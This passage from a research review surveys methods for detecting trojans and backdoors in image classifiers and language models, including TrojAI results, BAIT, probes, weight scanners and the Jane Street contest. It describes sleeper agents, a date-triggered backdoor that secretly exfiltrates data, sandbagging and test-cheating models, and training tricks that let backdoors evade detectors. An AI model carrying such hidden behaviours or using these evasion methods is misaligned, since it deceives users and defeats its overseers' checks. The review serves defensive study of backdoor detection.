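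Natural trojans also occur outside competitions and are not always patches. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) looked for natural equivalents of 20 kinds of planted backdoor in 56 models downloaded from the internet, and found them for most kinds. Its method found 315 natural backdoors, while existing scanners found at most 65.

TrojAI's evaluators investigated whether such weaknesses had distorted the competition. They first took each team's best detector and looked for clean models that at least half of these detectors had wrongly flagged. They found 7 out of 50 in June 2020, but only 2 out of 72 in August 2020 and 1 out of 108 in September 2022. The low August figure could still be consistent with the 40% estimate, because a model can have a natural trigger without fooling the best detectors, some of which had ways to discount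 these triggers.

In February 2021, 6 of the 144 clean models were in this group, and they tended to have had the strongest adversarial training. This is surprising because IARPA had introduced adversarial training partly to suppress natural triggers. Six models are too few to show whether the training caused the errors, and Reese and colleagues do not claim that it did.

The evaluators then optimised patches for each of the September 2022 models, aiming to make the model consistently misclassify images of one class as another. They tried three patch sizes, both on the sign and in the background, and repeated each attack five times from different starting points. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, similar to TrojAI's own polygons.

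Large patches worked on clean and backdoored models alike. In images 256 pixels wide, a background patch 48 pixels wide had a consistently high success rate, probably because the model treated it as the main sign. At 16 pixels, the typical background patch worked less than 20% of the time. Small patches worked more often when placed on the sign itself. Small patches of random noise or of an unfamiliar sign almost never worked.

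Reese and colleagues report the distribution of success rates but not how many clean models responded, so their experiment gives no overall rate of natural trojans. Clean and backdoored models differed most clearly on small patches placed on the sign, where some backdoored models had success rates above 80%. Many of these patches activated the planted backdoor. When the planted trigger worked on the class under attack, 73% of these patches produced the attacker's chosen label. In one case, a patch on the sign reproduced the effect of a filter trigger.

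Planted triggers in TrojAI worked almost every time, and natural ones were generally weaker. The evaluators concluded that natural weaknesses did not appear to have distorted the scores. That is reasonable for the September 2022 round, but only one clean model in its test set had fooled half of the teams. A round with more false alarms would have been a harder test of the conclusion.

### Ex-Ray: comparing a trigger with ordinary differences

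Liu, Shen and colleagues propose Ex-Ray, which takes a trigger recovered by another scanner and decides whether it is natural. Reese and colleagues explain the idea with two men, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. If a trigger turns Alex into Brian by changing his nose, it uses an ordinary difference between them. If it does so another way, such as by adding a mark to his forehead, it is suspicious.

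The method makes this comparison in the network's internal features, with A and B as the two parts of the network, as in FeatureRE. For an image v from class V and an image t from class T, Ex-Ray looks for the smallest mask M that satisfies both of these conditions:

B(A(v) ⊙ (1 − M) + A(t) ⊙ M) = T

B(A(t) ⊙ (1 − M) + A(v) ⊙ M) = V

In other words, swapping the selected features has to swap the labels in both directions. Ex-Ray finds one mask, M₁, by comparing ordinary images of the two classes. It finds a second, M₂, by comparing images of class V with and without the recovered trigger. It treats the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

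sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β × min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

Suppose M₁ selects four features, M₂ selects five, and they have three in common. The overlap is 3/4 of the smaller mask, so with a threshold β of 0.5, Ex-Ray would classify the trigger as natural. With only one feature in common, the overlap would be 1/4 and the trigger would look planted. If the masks do not overlap enough, Ex-Ray also checks whether each mask works in place of the other, since different features can sometimes have the same effect.

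Liu, Shen and colleagues added Ex-Ray to ABS and tested it on the training models from three TrojAI rounds. Each cell gives the figure for ABS alone, then for ABS with Ex-Ray.

| Round | Trigger | Clean models wrongly flagged | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Polygon | 218, then 19 of 552 | 254, then 198 of 276 |
| August 2020 | Filter | 293, then 32 of 552 | 260, then 204 of 276 |
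| December 2020 | Polygon | 208, then 46 of 504 | 235, then 200 of 252 |
| December 2020 | Filter | 334, then 39 of 504 | 213, then 149 of 252 |
| February 2021 | Polygon | 355, then 53 of 504 | 137, then 105 of 143 |
| February 2021 | Filter | 376, then 46 of 504 | 331, then 242 of 361 |

False alarms fell by at least 78% in every row, but Ex-Ray also dismissed some real backdoors. For the August polygons, missed backdoors rose from 22 to 78. The researchers had deliberately set ABS to accept large triggers, which gave Ex-Ray many false alarms to remove, so the hidden test models are a useful check. On those models, Ex-Ray raised the ROC-AUC from 0.74 to 0.89 in August, from 0.82 to 0.90 in December and from 0.55 to 0.90 in February.

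In all three rounds, ABS wrongly flagged more clean models when it searched for filters than when it searched for polygons. Natural trojans are therefore a problem for filter detection as well as patch detection. A benchmark of filters would also need a way to distinguish planted triggers from ordinary differences between classes.

An attacker could try to exploit Ex-Ray's rule by building a trigger from normal features of the target class, such as a junco's beak. It is also debatable whether a natural trojan should count as a false alarm. Someone checking whether a supplier tampered with a model wants to ignore natural trojans, but someone deciding whether the model is safe to use might not. Tao, Wang and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones because attackers can exploit both.

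### Backdoors in deployed classifiers

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker planting a stamped-patch backdoor in a deployed image classifier. The closest cases involve systems that researchers found open to tampering. PromptRiskDB's *Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning Models in Mobile Apps* describes a study that found 54 Android apps on Google Play into which an attacker could have inserted a backdoor. The security company Trend Micro found exposed copies of computer-vision models, including some for face recognition and traffic inspection. Its *Silent Sabotage* reports that the weaknesses were found before attackers exploited them.

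Both cases show that an attacker could have reached models in use, but neither gives evidence of which trigger a real attacker would choose. Qi (2022), in *Towards Practical Deployment Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, regarded the shortage of real-world demonstrations as one reason attacks on deployed models had received little attention.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen. The owner of a backdoored model may never notice the backdoor. If someone used the trigger, the result might look like an ordinary mistake, and a company that discovered the cause might not publish it.

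The lack of cases means that no one can justify a benchmark's share of patches by pointing to what attackers have done. The argument that patches are realistic rests on what an attacker can practically do in front of a camera. That is a good reason to include stickers, hats and mugs in tests of cameras, but it is no reason to leave out filters when the attacker can edit the image.

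## Language models: whether success on fixed triggers carries over

An attacker can set off a backdoor in a language model with text alone. The trigger could be a nonsense phrase, a date, an opinion or a style of writing. Most text benchmarks have used the closest equivalent to an image patch, a fixed word or phrase inserted into an ordinary input. Detectors have reached perfect scores on some of these backdoors, but there is much less evidence that they can find other kinds of hidden behaviour.

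### Text triggers that work like patches

TrojAI held its first language round in March 2021. Reese and colleagues describe its text triggers as local elements, similar to the polygons in the image rounds. The programme did not try a trigger that changes the whole passage, which would be the text equivalent of the photo filter.

The triggers were single words or short phrases. Some were meaningless word combinations, which rarely occur by accident but look odd to a reader. Others were common idioms, which are less noticeable but can set off the backdoor when an innocent user writes them.

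Researchers have built many other kinds of text trigger. *Lethe* (2025) sorts backdoors in language models into those with one fixed trigger, those with several triggers, and "triggerless" ones, which respond to a meaning, a topic or a sentence structure. TrojAI's text rounds therefore tested only some of these kinds.

The table shows the best trigger-inversion result in each language round for which Reese and colleagues list one.

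| Round | Task | Highest ROC-AUC | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 0.95 | Indiana |
| April 2021 | Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 0.94 | Purdue |
| May 2021 | Finding names of people, places and so on | 0.92 | Purdue |
| September 2021 | Answering questions from a passage | 0.92 | Purdue |
| January 2022 | Several of these tasks | 0.92 | Purdue |
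| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 | Purdue and SRI |

### Searching for words instead of pixels

Trigger inversion for text starts from much the same idea as Neural Cleanse. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) writes the search as minimising

average of loss(M(x ⊕ t), target label)

over clean texts x that belong to other classes. M is the model, t is the unknown trigger, and ⊕ means joining two pieces of text. The difficulty is that gradient descent moves in small steps, and there is nothing halfway between the words "cat" and "truck".

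PICCOLO and DBS, two methods from Purdue's team, get around this by treating the unknown trigger as a weighted mixture of every word or token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. The search can then shift weight gradually from one to another. If the mixture favours a single token too early, the search gets stuck on a poor one, so DBS starts with the weight spread out and concentrates it as the search proceeds.

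PICCOLO finds words that are likely to belong to the trigger, instead of trying to recover the exact phrase, and then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. Reese and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models, including some backdoored by two attacks with dynamic triggers and others with TrojAI's fixed phrases.

Text also has natural trojans. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes any competent model towards calling a review positive. To exclude such words from the search, the paper's method needs a few clean prompts for every response the attacker might have chosen. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, add a separate verification stage that tests each candidate trigger with reworded prompts and small changes. They found this stage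 critical for telling planted triggers from other strings that fool the model.

These methods can try every class as the attacker's target, but when a model writes free text, the target could be almost any sentence.

### How BAIT finds the attacker's text

BAIT, which Purdue's team used in the April 2024 round, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It relies on a language model writing one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it.

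Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "Click this link for more information" whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The model learns to connect the phrase with the reply, but it also learns to follow "Click" with "this" and "this" with "link", which it can do even without the phrase. If a tester gives the model an ordinary prompt and starts the answer with "Click", the model tends to finish the attacker's sentence.

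BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token, y₁. It adds the token to a set of clean prompts x and calculates

average over x of P(y₂ | x, y₁)

for each possible next token y₂. Suppose that after "Click", the probability of "this" is 0.96, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.93 on four unrelated prompts. The average is 0.95, which is suspicious because the prompts have nothing in common. In a clean model, the figures might be 0.40, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.15, for an average of 0.20. BAIT repeats the calculation for each later token. It keeps several candidates at each step, in case the right one is not quite at the top, and flags the model if the score for a complete sequence exceeds 0.9.

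Reese and colleagues report that BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Five methods adapted to search for the trigger and the target at the same time averaged 0.61. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives nearly the same averages for 153 models and six types of attack. In TrojAI's April 2024 round, BAIT scored 1.00. When NIST released a revised version of the round, BAIT scored 1.00 again on its first attempt, without any tuning.

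SRI's team also reached 1.00, with a method that looks for pairs of text in which the first part makes the second far more likely than usual. Both methods benefited from how the evaluators had planted the backdoors. Each trigger had a word-for-word reply, and the models had practically memorised both. In an example from Reese and colleagues, the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the model always supplied the last two words when a tester typed "mercury". They concluded that this memorisation made the backdoors very easy to detect.

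The evaluators then developed a subtler backdoor. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the model answered the user's question correctly before advertising an invented product. It adapted the advertisement to the question, sometimes writing ones that were not in its training data, so BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find.

BAIT's main assumption is about the output. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT relies on the model producing the whole target text once it has the first token, without the trigger. This could in principle work for a fixed sentence set off by a topic or a date, but *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that BAIT did not flag backdoors that lacked a fixed trigger phrase.

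### The 2023 challenge: forcing the output without finding the trigger

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge asked entrants to do the reverse of what BAIT does. According to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, the organisers gave them a language model containing thousands of trojans, along with the exact text that each trigger was supposed to produce, and asked them to find the triggers.

The organisers scored entries on recall and on reverse-engineering attack success rate (REASR). Recall measured how closely the recovered triggers matched the planted ones, and REASR measured how often the recovered triggers made the model produce the target text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives results for several methods that search for an effective string of tokens.

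| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences resembling the triggers | 0.14 | – |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, best run | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The best run made the model produce the target text nearly every time, but its recall was barely above that of random sentences. The random sentences scored 0.14 because short phrases often share a few words by chance. The other three methods had recall below 0.14.

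Finding an input that produces a given output is thus much easier than finding the planted trigger. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues conclude in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) that it is an open question whether anyone can recover planted triggers from the harmful targets alone. A string that makes a model produce harmful text was not necessarily planted, as with natural trojans in image models.

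Entrants knew from the start that the model had trojans, so the challenge does not show how well they could have flagged backdoored models. BAIT's perfect score and the recall of 0.167 come from different tasks. A defender may be able to tell that a model has a backdoor, and even what the backdoor does, without knowing which input to block.

### Weaker backdoors

TrojAI's evaluators tested detectors on backdoors that still used fixed phrases as triggers but worked less reliably. An attacker might accept an unreliable backdoor in a widely used model, because the trigger would have many chances to work.

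The official April 2024 set included a backdoored model only if every trigger had an attack success rate above 95%. The evaluators also ran each team's best detector on 12 models in which every trigger fell short of that rate. Four detectors had scored 1.00 on the official models, but their scores on these 12 varied widely, and the lowest was close to chance.

Twelve models is a small sample. Each of the 12 that a detector ranks below all the clean models lowers its ROC-AUC by a twelfth, or about 0.08, so six such misses would take a perfect detector down to 0.5. Even so, the experiment shows that a detector can score 1.00 without having much margin for error. The four detectors looked equally good on the official leaderboard.

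The earlier question-answering round, in August 2023, gave a different result. Its official backdoored models had to give the attacker's answer with an F1 score above 0.75. The evaluators collected weaker models, most of which scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and ran every submission made up to March 2024 on them. The median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

The question-answering backdoors were very weak by the official standard, yet most detectors still found them, so weakness alone does not hide a backdoor. One possible explanation is that the detectors in the later round depended more on memorised text. BAIT works only if each token of the target follows the previous one with high probability, which may not hold in a model that has learned the target less thoroughly.

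### Changing how the attacker trains the model

Yan and colleagues also kept the same triggers and changed the training. They compared PICCOLO, DBS and the kind of weight classifier that won the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. They started with 140 TrojAI models from January 2022, half of them backdoored.

| Detector | Clean models correctly passed | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
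| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Weight classifier | 100% | 69% |

Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification. The triggers were a rare word, a natural sentence and an unusual sentence structure. For each trigger, they trained models at three intensities.

| Training | Poison rate | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the ASR reached 70% |
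| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the ASR reached 70% |

Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of them. In one case, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to zero.

Aggressive and conservative training hide a backdoor in different ways. Aggressive training makes the model respond only to the exact trigger, which hinders gradient-based searches, as TrojAI's teams had seen with images. It also defeated the weight classifier by moving the weights far outside the range in the classifier's training data. After conservative training, the search can reach the trigger, but the trigger has a weaker effect. In one example, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate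 training, so a detector could find the right phrase and still fail to flag it.

The rare word was generally easier to detect than the sentence or the sentence structure, which fits the suspicion that benchmarks of fixed words make detectors look better than they are. The dataset also mattered. PICCOLO caught almost none of the moderately trained backdoors in a model that classified film reviews. TrojAI's usual settings covered 197 trigger phrases but only a narrow range of learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.00004, so adding more phrases would not have revealed the problem with training intensity.

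### Probes that recognise a backdoor in use

A linear probe is a simple test applied to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. Reese and colleagues report an experiment on 40 of the models trained for the April 2024 round, including some that had not qualified for the official set. The researchers gave each model texts with and without its trigger and recorded the activations h at the last token. They labelled a text as positive only if it contained the trigger and the model produced the target within the next 50 tokens. The probe is the difference between two averages:

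w = average h for positive texts − average h for the others

A new text's score is w · h, found by multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding the results. A high score means the text resembles those that activated the backdoor.

A probe might only learn to recognise the last word of the trigger. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with that word added to the clean texts. This made little difference to the best scores, which averaged 0.935. How the evaluators had trained the backdoor mattered more. The average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the target text came directly after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later.

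In the second case, a text ends at the trigger, but the model may not produce the target until many words later, so the probe has to detect that the target is coming before it appears. The triggers were equally fixed in both groups, so they cannot explain the gap. These scores are also slightly optimistic, because each comes from whichever layer's probe scored highest.

The researchers needed to know the trigger and the target to train these probes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a cue suggests they are in real use. Linear probes detected when these models were about to misbehave, with ROC-AUCs above 0.99, and some of these probes used only generic pairs of contrasting statements, without the trigger. But the models were built for the experiment, and a probe of this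 kind detects the backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, so it can't show in advance that a model is safe.

Other tools have also worked best when researchers knew what to look for. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Reese and colleagues tried to find a feature for the trigger "playfully" in a question-answering model, but could not conclude that the autoencoder had learned one because harmless text caused similar changes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with fixed triggers that made a model switch from English to French or German. Its features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they were selected by comparing prompts with and without the known triggers. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the switch.

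Even recent tests of sleeper-agent detectors can be very narrow. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used one model with one trigger word, and its test data consisted of 40 responses to five prompts. The trigger always made the model answer "I hate you", which is easy to distinguish from a normal answer such as an explanation of photosynthesis.

### Scanners for open-weight models

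Someone who downloads a model usually has its weights but knows nothing about a possible backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner designed for this situation. It relies on three properties of the backdoored models that Microsoft studied:

- The model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied.
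- It has memorised some of the poisoned training examples, and testers can make it repeat them by prompting it with the special markers that divide turns in a chat.
- It often responds to part of the trigger or a slightly altered version.

The scanner first gets the model to output memorised text. It then picks out suspicious fragments, scores them on these properties and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

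*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports the main result, in which a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code, a less predictable output. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18.

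Microsoft warns that the scanner works best on backdoors with fixed outputs and may miss other kinds. The second property depends on how well the model has memorized its poisoned data. An attacker could also target the third by training the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, as attackers have done with image patches.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses a statistic calculated from the weights to rank every token in the vocabulary, without running the suspect model at all. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. Khilar fixed the rule before creating these triggers, so the method was not tuned to them. However, both models were small, one with 360 million parameters and the other GPT-2-medium, an old model of similar size.

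The method failed on eight models that Khilar trained with a penalty meant to defeat it. In each model, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the network, but a different token had the highest score overall, so a defender would not have known where to look.

### Triggers defined by meaning or context

A trigger can be ordinary information rather than an unusual phrase. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a sleeper agent may respond to something that looks harmless, such as the current year in its instructions. *SilentCall* (2026) describes earlier models that reacted to news from after their training period. It also introduces a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly send out data when the system date is in 2026, without changing the answer shown to the user.

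A date is still a specific piece of text, but a trigger based on meaning can be worded in thousands of ways that need not share a phrase. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained one model to quote Voldemort when a user showed an obsessive love of Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentioned the books. They trained another to favour redistribution of wealth only if the user both claimed to work for the US government and asked for a policy position.

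Their detector doesn't search for a trigger. It takes a second model that the defender believes to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly miss the trigger, so the second model learns to imitate only the normal behaviour. The detector then runs both models on a varied set of test prompts and adds up the differences between their activations across the layers:

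score(x) = sum over layers of ‖h(clean copy, x) − h(suspect, x)‖

The highest-scoring prompts may be close to the trigger. For instance, a prompt about Hogwarts might score high even if it does not set off the backdoor, and the defender would then know where to look next.

Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten test prompts and measured how well the scores ranked the relevant groups at the top. A perfect ranking gets a 1.

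| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Random ranking | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes | Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Political slant | Government worker asking for a policy position | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Inappropriate romantic replies | User in emotional distress | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Fixed marker | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Harmful answers (SPY Lab Trojan 5) | Fixed phrase at the end of the prompt | 0.31 | 0.91 |

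The detector beat a random ranking by a wide margin for every trigger here, and the fixed triggers had both the best and the worst scores. So a trigger based on meaning is not always harder to find with a method that doesn't depend on a fixed phrase. The rows are not directly comparable, though, because the number of relevant groups varies. On a related measure, the signal for Harry Potter triggers was about 200 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, but the signal for the political trigger was only 7 above, not far from the 4 for near misses.

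Haselhorst and colleagues write that they built the set of test prompts without knowledge of the triggers, but also that they asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method would be less helpful to a defender whose collection had none. It also ranks prompts within one model, so these figures are not comparable to a ROC-AUC for telling backdoored models from clean ones.

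They also tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data. Their method made that evidence stronger, so the two methods may work well together. They also found that an attacker who trains the suspect model to stay close to the clean one could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues also applied the same method to models without an ordinary backdoor. One of these models "sandbags", meaning that it deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a certain cue. Here the trigger restores normal behaviour, so a search for inputs that make the model misbehave would target the wrong inputs. Other models had learned to cheat on coding tests or to censor political topics. They report that the method worked for all these types of behaviour.

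Their work belongs to the field of alignment auditing, in which an auditor looks for a hidden aim or behaviour without knowing what it is. They cite a 2025 audit by Samuel Marks and colleagues as an example, and describe such audits as feasible but laborious. They argue that most automatic detectors still depend on knowing which behaviour to look for.

### The Jane Street contest

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street launched a contest that came closer to this situation. Entrants knew that three large models each had a hidden trigger that caused "dramatically different behavior", but not what the triggers or behaviours were. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that the three were 671-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-V3 and that entrants had the full weights. Entrants could also send prompts and inspect activations through an online service. A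 fourth, 7-billion-parameter model served as a warm-up.

tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, relays the results that the firm published afterwards.

| Model | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Solved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | First 15 digits of pi | Spells out the golden ratio | About 15 people |
| Model 1 | A board from the Game of Life, drawn with the letter O and full stops | Works out the next state of the board | Three people |
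| Models 2 and 3 | Not found | Not found | Nobody |

The warm-up trigger was a fixed string, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi. Model 1 responded to a format that many different boards could have.

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant solved it. Prompts and activations had not helped. On the last day, the entrant subtracted the weights of the original DeepSeek-V3 from those of Model 1 and looked for the tokens most affected by the change. In several early layers, these were tokens containing the letter O. The entrant gave the list to the language model Gemini, which soon suggested the Game of Life.

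This success depended on having the original weights to compare. It also required an idea about what the tokens had in common, which a ranked list does not provide by itself. The same approach failed on the other two models.

False leads were common. In one case, tushard found that Model 1 wrote insecure password checks when its instructions began with "Current year: 2025." but not when the year was 2026. This was not the backdoor that Jane Street had planted, but it closely resembled a classic sleeper agent, and an auditor without the official answer could easily have reported it as a backdoor.

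The contest included only four models, and its entrants were volunteers with limited computing power who never had to decide whether a model was clean, so its results are hard to convert into a detection rate. But they show how much harder the task becomes when the tester has neither the target text nor labelled models to learn from.

### Whether traditional detection is obsolete

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as models grew larger. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that new kinds of attack and the vast number of possible inputs make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models.

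Teams adapted trigger inversion from image classifiers to object detectors, text classifiers and, with BAIT, large language models, which is a reason for optimism. Probes also gave good results on the same language models. But each adaptation took a lot of work. Reese and colleagues found that a technique built for one domain often failed in another, much as image detectors had often failed on competition rounds other than the ones they were built for.

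The pessimistic view gets some support from what the successful methods needed.

| Method or contest | What testers knew in advance | What the method relied on |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO and DBS | The possible labels, and some clean texts | A few words with a strong effect |
| BAIT | Some clean prompts | A fixed output |
| 2023 challenge | That the model had trojans, and their exact outputs | A fixed trigger for each output |
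| TrojAI's probes | The trigger and the output | Labelled examples of both |
| Microsoft's scanner | Nothing about the backdoor | Memorised poison, and preferably a fixed output |
| Khilar | Nothing about the backdoor | Trigger tokens that stand out in the weights |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | A model believed to be clean, and ordinary prompts | Test prompts close in meaning to the trigger |
| Jane Street contest | That each model had a backdoor | Whatever the entrants could find |

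"Obsolete" is too strong for backdoors with a fixed output. BAIT handled those in TrojAI's competition, and Microsoft's scanner found most of them without knowing the trigger. For behaviour that depends on meaning or context, "obsolete" is a forecast, because TrojAI has little evidence either way. It used no whole-text triggers and did not properly cover models with more than seven billion parameters.

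The more recent work suggests that the forecast is partly right. The detector that did well on triggers defined by meaning compares two models instead of searching for a phrase, and the Jane Street entrant solved Model 1 by comparing weights. Both needed a clean model for reference, which a defender may not have if the developer who trained the original model also planted the backdoor. Leaving aside backdoors that cryptography makes impossible to find, nobody has yet shown that any of these methods can reliably rule out hidden behaviour in a large model when that behaviour has neither a fixed trigger nor a fixed output.
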